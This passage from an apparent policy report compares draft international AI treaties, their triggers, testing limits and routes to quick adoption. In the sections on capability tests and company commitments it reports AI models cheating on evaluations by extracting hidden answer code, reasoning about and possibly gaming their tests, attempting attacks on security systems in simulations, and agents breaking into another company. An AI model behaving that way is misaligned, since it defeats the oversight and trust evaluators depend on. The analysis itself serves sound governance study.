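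Because the council decides by consensus, the text as written appears to let the United States or China block a finding that it had broken the agreement, or a short-notice inspection of its own sites. The most controversial article allows members to act against anyone they have credible evidence is developing superintelligence, including states outside the agreement. They could use sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews such a strike afterwards, but it could condemn an American or Chinese one only if the attacker agreed.

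Scher and colleagues base this article on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right arises when an armed attack occurs, and many international lawyers would deny that training an AI model counts as one. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of states that never joined it. A foreign ministry's lawyers would probably raise both objections immediately.

The agreement's duties would begin as soon as it entered into force. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a later trigger, because developers can't reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, governments also have to control how people run it, which takes more invasive measures than limiting new training. This is their main disagreement with the Observatory, whose treaty works only if testers notice the danger in time. MIRI nevertheless expects that a crisis or near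 miss might make governments willing to act. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for rapid adoption when that happens, and their text is fully off-the-shelf.

Scher and colleagues leave much of their draft treaty's detail, including precise definitions of an AI chip and a chip factory, to annexes that nobody has written. They describe their numbers as best guesses. None of the fifteen articles covers ratification or entry into force, although the 120-day deadline runs from the date the treaty enters into force.

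### The same institute's other answer

A sister draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It covers the same fifteen subjects and sets the same limits on training, but its governing structure is very different, which shows how unsettled the main political question is.

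| | Draft on the book's website | MIRI agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Approval for medium-sized training runs | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval | Both American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
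| Budget | All members pay, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members pay |
| Amendments | Every member must accept, or none object within 90 days if the council recommends the change | The council decides |

Other states could outvote China on an inspection of a Chinese data centre under the first text but not under the second. The two texts come from the same institute and are at most a few months apart, yet they differ on a choice that real negotiators might spend months on.

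The website draft was written by people who say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. In one place it refers to verification by "AIAI", evidently meaning the International Superintelligence Agency that it would create. That error is easy to correct, but such slips suggest that no legal team has reviewed the text line by line.

MIRI expects that governments would take smaller steps before adopting the agreement. In the path it describes, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about important systems and give notice of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them together, and other countries join later. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario,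 not a recommendation.

A crisis would probably cut this sequence short. Governments could adopt the text quickly, but they couldn't make up for joint tests that had never happened, so the limits would depend on verification methods that neither side had tried. For this treaty, the early steps may be more useful preparation than the articles.

### The older proposals

Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier treaties. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It set a compute threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, which members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review. An international organisation would handle monitoring, enforcement and research. A companion paper proposed that only a multinational consortium could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. By September 2026 Miotti no longer wanted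 a global regulator, so he might not promote the treaty as it stands.

The threshold of 10²¹ FLOP was extremely low. Based on MIRI's figures, a well-funded university lab with sixteen H100s would pass it in about 17 hours. A government that adopted this text today would bring a great deal of ordinary academic research under international supervision.

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would create a commission and a joint laboratory. Only the laboratory could build models using more than 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. The campaign group PauseAI proposed an international AI safety agency and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Starting thresholds across the drafts range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Government rules started at the top of this range or above it. The EU's AI Act used 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used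 10²⁶. The range matters for preparation because treaties at its two ends would regulate almost entirely different groups of people.

In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a different kind of treaty, a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. It aims to share the benefits of AI, address its risks and make legitimate decisions about it, and it lists nine possible protocols. Its limits are qualitative. Only an international laboratory could develop a system above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Governments could adopt such a convention without agreeing on numerical limits, but it would do little until they had negotiated the protocols.

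José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars who favour this kind of treaty, warn that it could stay too general. They advise listing the protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them, and specifying in the convention itself how compliance will be verified. This advice matters more in an emergency, because a convention adopted in the first weeks after an accident could satisfy the public's demand for action and leave the protocols to be negotiated after attention had moved on.

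### How ready is each text?

For comparison, the table includes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on training.

| Text | Form | Conditional? | Central body or network | Negotiated by governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
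| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2024–25 | List of provisions | Partly: audits from the start, a pause if an institute finds unacceptable risk | Network of national institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | None known |
| MIRI agreement, 2025 | Fifteen articles; annexes unwritten | No | Central body under American and Chinese vetoes | None known |
| Draft on the book's website, 2025 | Fifteen articles; annexes unwritten | No | Central agency with an elected council | None known |
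| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Written in the style of a treaty | No | Central organisation | None known |
| Bilge | Written in the style of a treaty | No | Central commission and laboratory | None known |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Written in the style of a treaty | No | Central agency | None known |
| Cass-Beggs and others, 2024 | Outline with nine possible protocols | Partly: a ban above "unacceptable" risk until controls exist | Joint laboratory; the rest depends on the protocols | None known |
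| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Adopted treaty | No | Meetings of members; national authorities | Yes |

The last column matters more than the second. A minister who picked up the MIRI agreement after a disaster would be reading one side's opening position. Officials negotiating a text discover which clauses the others can't accept, and usually put the rival wordings in square brackets. A draft full of brackets looks less finished than MIRI's but is often closer to adoption, because everybody knows which disputes remain. Some governments in Vienna in 1986 had a similar advantage, because their own experts had helped write the nuclear guidelines.

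Negotiators would have to work out, for example, how to include Taiwan. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so monitoring chip factories would achieve little without it, but China would not accept it as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty and let inspectors in, as it does for nuclear safeguards through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That might well work, but American and Chinese officials would have to agree on the exact wording, and they could easily still be negotiating when the political opening created by a crisis closes.

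MIRI's draft specifies how to share some of the burdens that earlier texts in other fields left unassigned. It sets the same limits for everyone, and the council's members pay for the technical body. Equal limits would still constrain the leader most, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement. American negotiators would presumably want something in return.

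Some clauses are much readier than others. The wording on withdrawal comes largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, and the short-notice "challenge" inspections are modelled on the same treaty. Officials in both countries have been familiar with these provisions for decades. They have no such experience with a list of permitted AI techniques, or with interviewing researchers to check that they haven't been improving algorithms. Familiarity is limited evidence that a provision works, though, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues say that precedent shows a mechanism is feasible, not that it will be effective.

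By the criteria of Wilkinson and colleagues, the Observatory's outline makes the best use of existing institutions, and the framework convention is the most modular, though its modules have only titles so far. The MIRI agreement has the clearest red lines but is hard to split up. Its drafters expect governments to spread its contents over several treaties, but the training ban is hard to verify unless states have also gathered their chips in buildings open to inspectors.

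All seven texts are also aimed mainly at the most powerful general-purpose systems. Wilkinson and colleagues give three examples of a possible crisis: a financial failure, the misuse of autonomous weapons and the loss of control over an AI system. None of the drafts appears to have finished articles for the first two.

### Will the text be out of date?

Most of a treaty can be drafted early with little risk that advances in AI will make it outdated before it is needed. Rules on who can request an inspection, how long a state has to answer a complaint or how a state can leave the treaty don't depend on what AI systems can do. The clauses that become outdated are those that use a technical quantity as a proxy for danger.

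As algorithms improve, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, so both of the agreement's main limits would have to shrink at that rate to stay equally strict. The 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974 doesn't have this problem, because a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was then.

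| Years after drafting | Training ban with the same effect | Largest unmonitored cluster with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 of an H100 |

These figures divide by three each year and assume that the trend continues. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. On that basis, the cluster limit would fall to the level of a home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years, and the approach would stop being practical. Progress also comes in jumps, and a treaty's drafters would have little warning of the next one. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounts for a sevenfold saving on its own.

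Definitions also become outdated. The MIRI texts divide training into a first phase and later phases, but AlphaGo, the leading Go-playing system in 2016, doesn't fit that division well, and future systems may not either. PauseAI's threshold includes models likely to exceed GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023 but has since fallen well behind. Institutions' names change as well. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute by the time the Observatory's paper appeared in March 2025.

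A draft treaty becomes most seriously outdated when the danger shifts to something it doesn't cover. MIRI's draft agreement limits training and is based on the assumption that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous to run. If governments had adopted it after OpenAI's agents broke into another company in the summer of 2026, they would have banned larger successors, but running the existing models would still have been legal.

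Older treaties accommodate change by keeping technical detail out of the main text. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended, and each country settles the details of inspections in a separate agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member.

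The MIRI agreement has several procedures for making changes, which work at different speeds. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits on training or chips immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The body can also propose ordinary technical changes, subject to a veto. Changes to the articles need the council's consensus, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. That conference would be much too slow on its own, since the limits would loosen 27-fold between meetings. Even with yearly meetings, as in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, they would loosen threefold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think these thresholds may need revising every couple of months, in which time the same trend would loosen them by about 20 per cent.

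Under the emergency power, a tightened limit lapses after a month unless both the United States and China approve it. This is a weakness, because either government could restore the outdated limit by doing nothing. In the draft on the book's website, a simple majority of the council can keep the change, which better protects the limit from becoming outdated but is harder for a great power to accept.

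Flexible rules are also harder to ratify. Under the MIRI agreement, amendments take effect once the council agrees, even if other members object. India's or Brazil's parliament would therefore be approving a text that two foreign governments could rewrite. Putting the numbers in an annex and limiting how far the council can change them would make the agreement easier to accept, but members would need another full negotiation if AI progress made those limits too narrow.

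Annexes and technical bodies can respond to new technology only once a treaty is in force, so these procedures can't keep a draft up to date before a crisis. MIRI's ban on research into better algorithms would slow the rate at which the limits become outdated, but it also has no effect until the treaty is in force. If algorithms have improved at the estimated rate, the training limit is already nearly three times looser in effect than it was in November 2025.

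The Observatory leaves its threshold blank, so its text can't go out of date in this way, but institutes would have to agree on a number during the emergency. Drafters could instead write a formula that lowers the limit for each year since a stated date, or publish new figures every few months. Publishing new figures would need only a small group of experts and would account for jumps that a formula misses. No one seems to have published such updates yet. When Scher and colleagues republished their proposal in a 2026 conference volume, the training limits were unchanged.

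## What should activate a conditional AI treaty, and who should decide?

A conditional treaty needs a trigger that the American and Chinese governments will both recognise when it happens. Drafters have to choose the trigger before anyone has seen the AI system that might set it off, and they have to choose who announces that it has happened. A vague trigger gives a reluctant government an easy excuse not to act, but a precise one won't by itself make governments act. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing trigger was an exact percentage, and its members never used the system.

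### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | How early it acts | How easily states can dispute it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Before the system exists | Not very easily, once they agree what to count | Move work into a phase that doesn't count |
| Measured capability | Before harm, if the tests work | Very easily | Make the system score badly |
| Finding by a scientific body | Somewhat later than the tests it relies on | Fairly easily | Influence appointments or withhold evidence |
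| Incident of set severity | After the harm | Fairly easily, over cause and scale | Hide the incident or understate it |
| Political vote | At any time, but probably after a shock | Hardly at all, once the vote has passed | Vote no |

A computation threshold can trigger the treaty earliest because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before starting it. Computation is also a physical resource that inspectors can count. But Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether to count only the computation used in the first phase of training, or also what is used to improve the model later and to run it. If the treaty left out a phase, a developer close to the threshold could shift work into it.

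A treaty triggered by a model passing 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute would also become active on the day it entered into force, because at least 50 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. To keep the treaty dormant, drafters would have to set the threshold above any training run so far and guess what a model trained with that much compute could do. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test, which is how Scholefield and colleagues use it.

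An incident is the easiest trigger to explain to the public, but a treaty activated by one comes too late for the first victims. Drafters would also have to set a threshold for severity in deaths, money or something similar, and a very informative incident may do too little damage to meet it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, but this probably wouldn't have activated a treaty that required a set number of deaths. The country where an accident starts also holds most of the evidence, as the Soviet Union did for 68 hours after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986.

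Activating a treaty by vote lets governments respond to dangers its drafters didn't foresee. But it also means that governments must settle much of what they had hoped to settle beforehand after the crisis has begun. EU governments could have held a vote of this kind on refugees in 2015 but never did.

A scientific body could weigh evidence that no single test captures. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, suggests that such a body can agree on how to describe the research. Deciding that a particular company's model is dangerous would be much harder, because the members would know which government their decision would hurt.

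### What can a capability test establish?

Most advocates of conditional rules have measured capability in mind as the trigger. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such rules in 2023, gives the example of a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the "tripwire" if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent.

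In the ideal test, researchers would recruit people like this, give half of them the model, and see who succeeded in making and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Researchers could set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They could have a human expert play the AI to learn which steps advice helps with most. Or they could ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is quick and cheap and was the usual method in 2024.

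The test questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and noted that more powerful models are released before such studies finish.

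Treaty testers would face the same choice between a quick but inconclusive test and a conclusive one that takes so long that developers have released newer models by the time it ends.

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways, and the last column applies an imaginary treaty that activates at 40 hours.

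| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Treaty with a 40-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Dormant |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Active |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Active |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Even if governments had agreed to discard the cheating attempts, the true value could have been well below 40 hours or far above it. The prompts and exact task wording may also affect how often a model cheats, so a treaty would have to specify those too.

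The standard method lowers a model's score when it cheats, which makes sense for measuring whether the model can do honest work. In a treaty, this would have a perverse effect, because a model that cheated more would be less likely to activate the duties. Finding a hole in a test environment is also a skill, and the drafters of a treaty about dangerous AI might well want to count it.

METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. A panel with discretion could have reached the same conclusion even while the hypothetical numerical trigger produced contradictory results. But OpenAI had supplied those scores, and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat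 its work as formal oversight.

A treaty triggered by test scores would also give some parties a reason to skew the results. Companies usually want high scores, but a developer facing a halt would prefer to score just under the threshold. It could try to lower its score by prompting the model carelessly or submitting a weaker version. A government that had fallen behind would want its rival to cross the threshold, and might press for the rival's results to be interpreted as showing greater capability.

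A model may distort its own test results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which China is especially unlikely to grant to foreigners.

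One common safeguard is a buffer, which starts the duty when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near. Nobody knows how wide the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose, for illustration, that testers examine 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. That produces 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of alarms are true. When most models are safe, even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than true ones.

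| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models caught, of 50 | Safe models flagged, of 950 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Two independent tests, either positive | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |
| Two tests, both positive, but the second merely repeats the first half the time | 36 | 52 | 41% |

Requiring two positive tests raises the share of alarms that are correct from 30 to about 77 per cent, but it cuts the share of dangerous models detected from 80 to 64 per cent. The treaty would miss 18 dangerous models instead of ten. Fewer false alarms may not justify that if one of the extra eight could cause a catastrophe.

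The improvement also depends on the tests being independent, and they probably wouldn't be. A model that recognises one test and hides its ability can do the same on the next. Both teams would rely on the same developer for access, and they might use the same public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. The company was concerned that the training data might have included the material, so it built another version from 20 more recent flaws. If a second laboratory had run the original benchmark, its result would have been open to the same doubt.

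In the last row of the table, the second test copies the first verdict half the time, and most of the improvement disappears. Independent tests would probably require different methods as well as different testers.

Testing fewer harmless models would help more reliably. If 20 per cent of the models tested were dangerous, two thirds of the alarms from a single test would be true. A compute threshold can screen out some of the harmless models. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If testers examine a safe model four times, with an independent 10 per cent chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34 per cent.

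Whether 30 per cent is too low depends on what an alarm triggers. With one test, governments would order 95 needless halts for every 40 needed ones. This is worthwhile if a needed halt prevents more than about 2.4 times the harm that a needless one causes. Many governments might accept that ratio for a two-week hold on a single model, but few would for a worldwide stop to training. Drafters could therefore attach a small duty to the first alarm, such as admitting a second team of testers, and reserve a general halt for stronger evidence.

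### Who should make the decision?

The AI safety institutes, which would judge the risk under the Observatory's treaty, already have staff who test advanced models. Institutes from friendly countries can work together, as the American and British ones did on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But each institute answers to a government that may want its own companies to win, so an American institute's approval of an American model would not reassure the Chinese government, however good the institute's work.

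An expert panel drawn from many countries could be more impartial, especially if its members served fixed terms and published the reasons for their decisions. It would still need someone to give it access to the model, and governments would argue over who sat on it.

A council of governments has the authority that a panel lacks. If its members have vetoes, as in the MIRI agreement, the United States or China could block a finding against its own companies. Removing the veto would make obstruction more public and embarrassing, but a great power that lost an important vote could still ignore it or withdraw. That pressure might be enough to make a government accept a short hold on one model, but probably not to make it give up a lead in AI.

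Automatic activation avoids the problem only when the measurement is clear. Otherwise the argument moves to the officials who do the measuring.

A treaty could compromise between an automatic trigger and a vote by letting an expert finding take effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it. The World Trade Organization uses a strong version of this rule for trade disputes, in which a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States could not block rulings it disliked, so it blocked appointments to the appeals body until, in December 2019, too few of its members remained to hear new cases. An AI treaty with this kind of rule would need a way to fill empty seats on its expert body without every government's consent.

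Whether a treaty requires evidence of danger or evidence of safety may matter as much as who decides. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe. The second standard could activate a treaty weeks earlier, as OpenAI's statements about its Astra model illustrate. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the highest risk level in its safety policy. On 1 September, 25 days later, it declared that Astra had reached that level.

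A treaty triggered by a "cannot rule out" finding would have had a head start of more than three weeks. But as tests get easier for new models to pass, this standard could leave the treaty permanently active. Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its models posed a low biological risk. Drafters could use the looser standard for a short hold and require a positive finding of danger to extend it.

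### How would the emergency end?

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published an argument about the emergency powers of American state governors. Much of it also applies to treaties. Cato wants governments to set the limits of these powers before an AI emergency, when someone might be tempted to abuse them. It argues that a governor should need objective, verifiable findings to use the powers, for instance from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would an AI company's internal warning that nobody outside the company had examined.

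Under the proposal, a declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. An approved declaration would still expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states limited governors' emergency powers only after governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. The Cato Institute thinks that acting so late made the reforms needlessly partisan.

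Independent findings and a closed list of powers would suit a treaty well. Governments would be more willing to sign if they knew that a trigger could stop certain training runs but could not, for example, force them to hand over model weights. The automatic lapse would suit a treaty less well. In an American state, one legislature decides whether the emergency continues, but in a council with vetoes, either great power could end a halt by refusing to renew it, as with the emergency limits in MIRI's draft.

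Fourteen days also looks short for a technical question. OpenAI needed 25 days to reach a firm finding about its own model, even with full access to it, and an outside panel would presumably need longer. A treaty could allow 60 days before the first renewal and let the panel end the halt sooner.

A fixed end date would ease the fear that a temporary measure will become permanent, but the treaty would also need conditions for releasing a company's model from the halt. If drafters can't say what evidence would end a halt, governments will reasonably suspect that no evidence would. Training might resume, for example, once two teams had tried and failed to break the model's containment. The affected government could ask for a review at any time, and the panel would have to publish its reasons for refusing.

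### Have companies kept their if-then commitments?

AI companies have been trying out triggers since 2023 through if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific measure if a specific capability or risk appears. In a May 2024 *Science* article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended that companies make these commitments until regulation was ready, and that governments adopt rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached set milestones.

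Karnofsky's paper followed that September. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies, and 16 companies had said they would produce something similar. Karnofsky liked the idea partly because people who disagreed about when danger would arrive could still agree on what to do if it did. Karnofsky (2024) reported in December that industry leaders and governments were showing significant interest.

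In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that he thought the approach would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. He also suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model.

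Anthropic's policy had some success. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. Laws in California, New York and the EU began to require companies to publish safety frameworks, which is a much weaker requirement than making a company stop.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with narrower ones. It will now delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if its own safeguards are weaker and it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety.

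The new policy goes well beyond Karnofsky's escape clause, which kept the duty to pause unless a reckless rival was close. Under the new policy, Anthropic has that duty only when it can establish facts about other companies. Those facts are hard to establish in a close race, so the duty may rarely apply.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models had approached the thresholds without clearly passing them, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

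The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. Anthropic also keeps changing the policy, and lists three further versions by 26 May, all within about three months of the rewrite.

Changing a threshold is sometimes reasonable, since people choose thresholds before they understand the technology. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger because it no longer thought the level it had chosen was dangerous enough. But *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that AI systems have already met or nearly met the conditions people would have set for a pause in 2020, such as an AI appearing to deceive its makers, and that no pause followed. Outsiders can't easily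 tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because the old one was inconvenient.

OpenAI changed its commitment on high-risk models before the commitment was needed. Under its 2023 policy, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below after safeguards, so a score of "critical", the top level, in effect meant stopping development. The 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, instead requires safeguards during development that sufficiently reduce the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, notes that the company had not yet said how it would respond to a model rated "critical".

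Astra forced OpenAI to specify one. The company defines the critical level in cybersecurity partly as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, before it had a firm finding on whether Astra had reached that level, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was critical.

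OpenAI said in the announcement that the safeguards were now good enough for release and that the model would be available soon, with its most advanced cyber abilities going first to a small group of testers. As evidence, it described a simulated test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The result is less reassuring if Astra behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, said that the company paused internal training or held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

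OpenAI therefore kept to its 2025 policy, by its own account, even though the delays were costly. It is hard to attribute this to the if-then commitment alone, because the company was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which it says led to the two-week pause. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran many of the tests and judged the safeguards. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. No government would accept this arrangement for a rival country's companies.

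Companies' promises to act when their models reach set thresholds show that a developer can stop a large training run, that safeguards can be ready when a model needs them, and that reaching a definite finding may take weeks. They also show that thresholds that look clear on paper become ambiguous as models approach them. This ambiguity would be a bigger problem in a treaty, because a government would have to convince a rival that the evidence justified a halt, whereas Anthropic could resolve its doubts by adding safeguards to its own models.

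The promises are much weaker evidence about whether states would comply. A company can rewrite its policy with its board's approval, while a state needs the other members' consent to change a treaty, or has to withdraw openly. Anthropic retreated mainly because it could not bind its competitors. A treaty would address that problem, so the retreat doesn't show that a binding version would fail. OpenAI's pauses don't show that a binding version would succeed either, because the company chose when to stop and start again.

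Anthropic's remaining promises depend on what its competitors are doing, and the company admits that it will often know too little to tell whether the conditions for those promises are met. Treaty inspectors could supply some of the missing information, but only if governments let them into the laboratories before the treaty is triggered.

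## How could a prepared agreement take effect within weeks?

A treaty's trigger has no effect until the treaty binds some states, and governments that have only a prepared text still need to adopt it and bring it into force. The 1986 nuclear notification convention entered into force 31 days after its adoption, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still hasn't after thirty years, largely because it requires particular states to join first.

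### Six legal routes

Governments have at least six ways to bring an agreement into effect quickly. A low ratification requirement and provisional application work for a new treaty. The others require an existing treaty or organisation.

| Route | Precedent | Time taken | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low number of ratifications | Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | 31 days from adoption | States that join |
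| Provisional application | Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013 | 24 days from the attack | States that choose to apply the treaty early |
| Protocol to a framework convention | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 15 months from adoption | States that ratify the protocol |
| Amendment that binds unless states object | Aviation security rules, 2001–02 | Under ten months from the attacks | All members except those that opt out |
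| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1373, 2001 | 17 days from the attacks | Every UN member |
| New task from a governing body | Chemical weapons inspectors, 2018 | 115 days from the attack | Mainly the organisation's own staff |

The 1986 convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect thirty days later. A state could consent by signature alone, according to the text published by the Centre for International Law. But a treaty that takes effect with three members may not include the states it needs. The Soviet Union did not ratify the convention until December 1986, and the United States did not ratify it until September 1988.

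States can fill some of that gap by applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The 1986 convention let any state apply it provisionally by making a declaration. A commentary published by the United Nations quotes a definition of provisional application as "binding adherence" to the treaty's terms. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified.

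The best precedent from a crisis is Syria's entry into the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. A nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people on 21 August, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September Syria joined the convention and declared that it would apply it at once, without waiting the usual thirty days. The convention has no clause on provisional application, but no other member objected. International inspectors arrived on 1 October, 41 days after the attack. This speed depended on a treaty finished twenty years earlier and an organisation with trained inspectors. Syria still secretly kept some of its chemical weapons and used them again.

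A state can also end its provisional application of a treaty much more easily than it can usually withdraw from one that is in force. Russia ended its provisional application of the energy treaty in 2009 with sixty days' notice. The UN General Assembly (2021) annexed the guidelines from the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) to a resolution that December. During the drafting, one member of the Commission stressed the "entirely voluntary" character of provisional application, and another supported letting states end it for any reason. An AI treaty could require longer notice, so that a government could not drop its duties the week before a large training run.

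Provisional application does not bring a treaty into force, so if the treaty creates a governing council, states may be carrying out their duties before the council that should supervise them formally exists. The UN Secretariat's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013) recounts that early proposals for Article 25 used the phrase "provisional entry into force", but governments changed this to provisional "application". Drafters would need to provide for an interim council.

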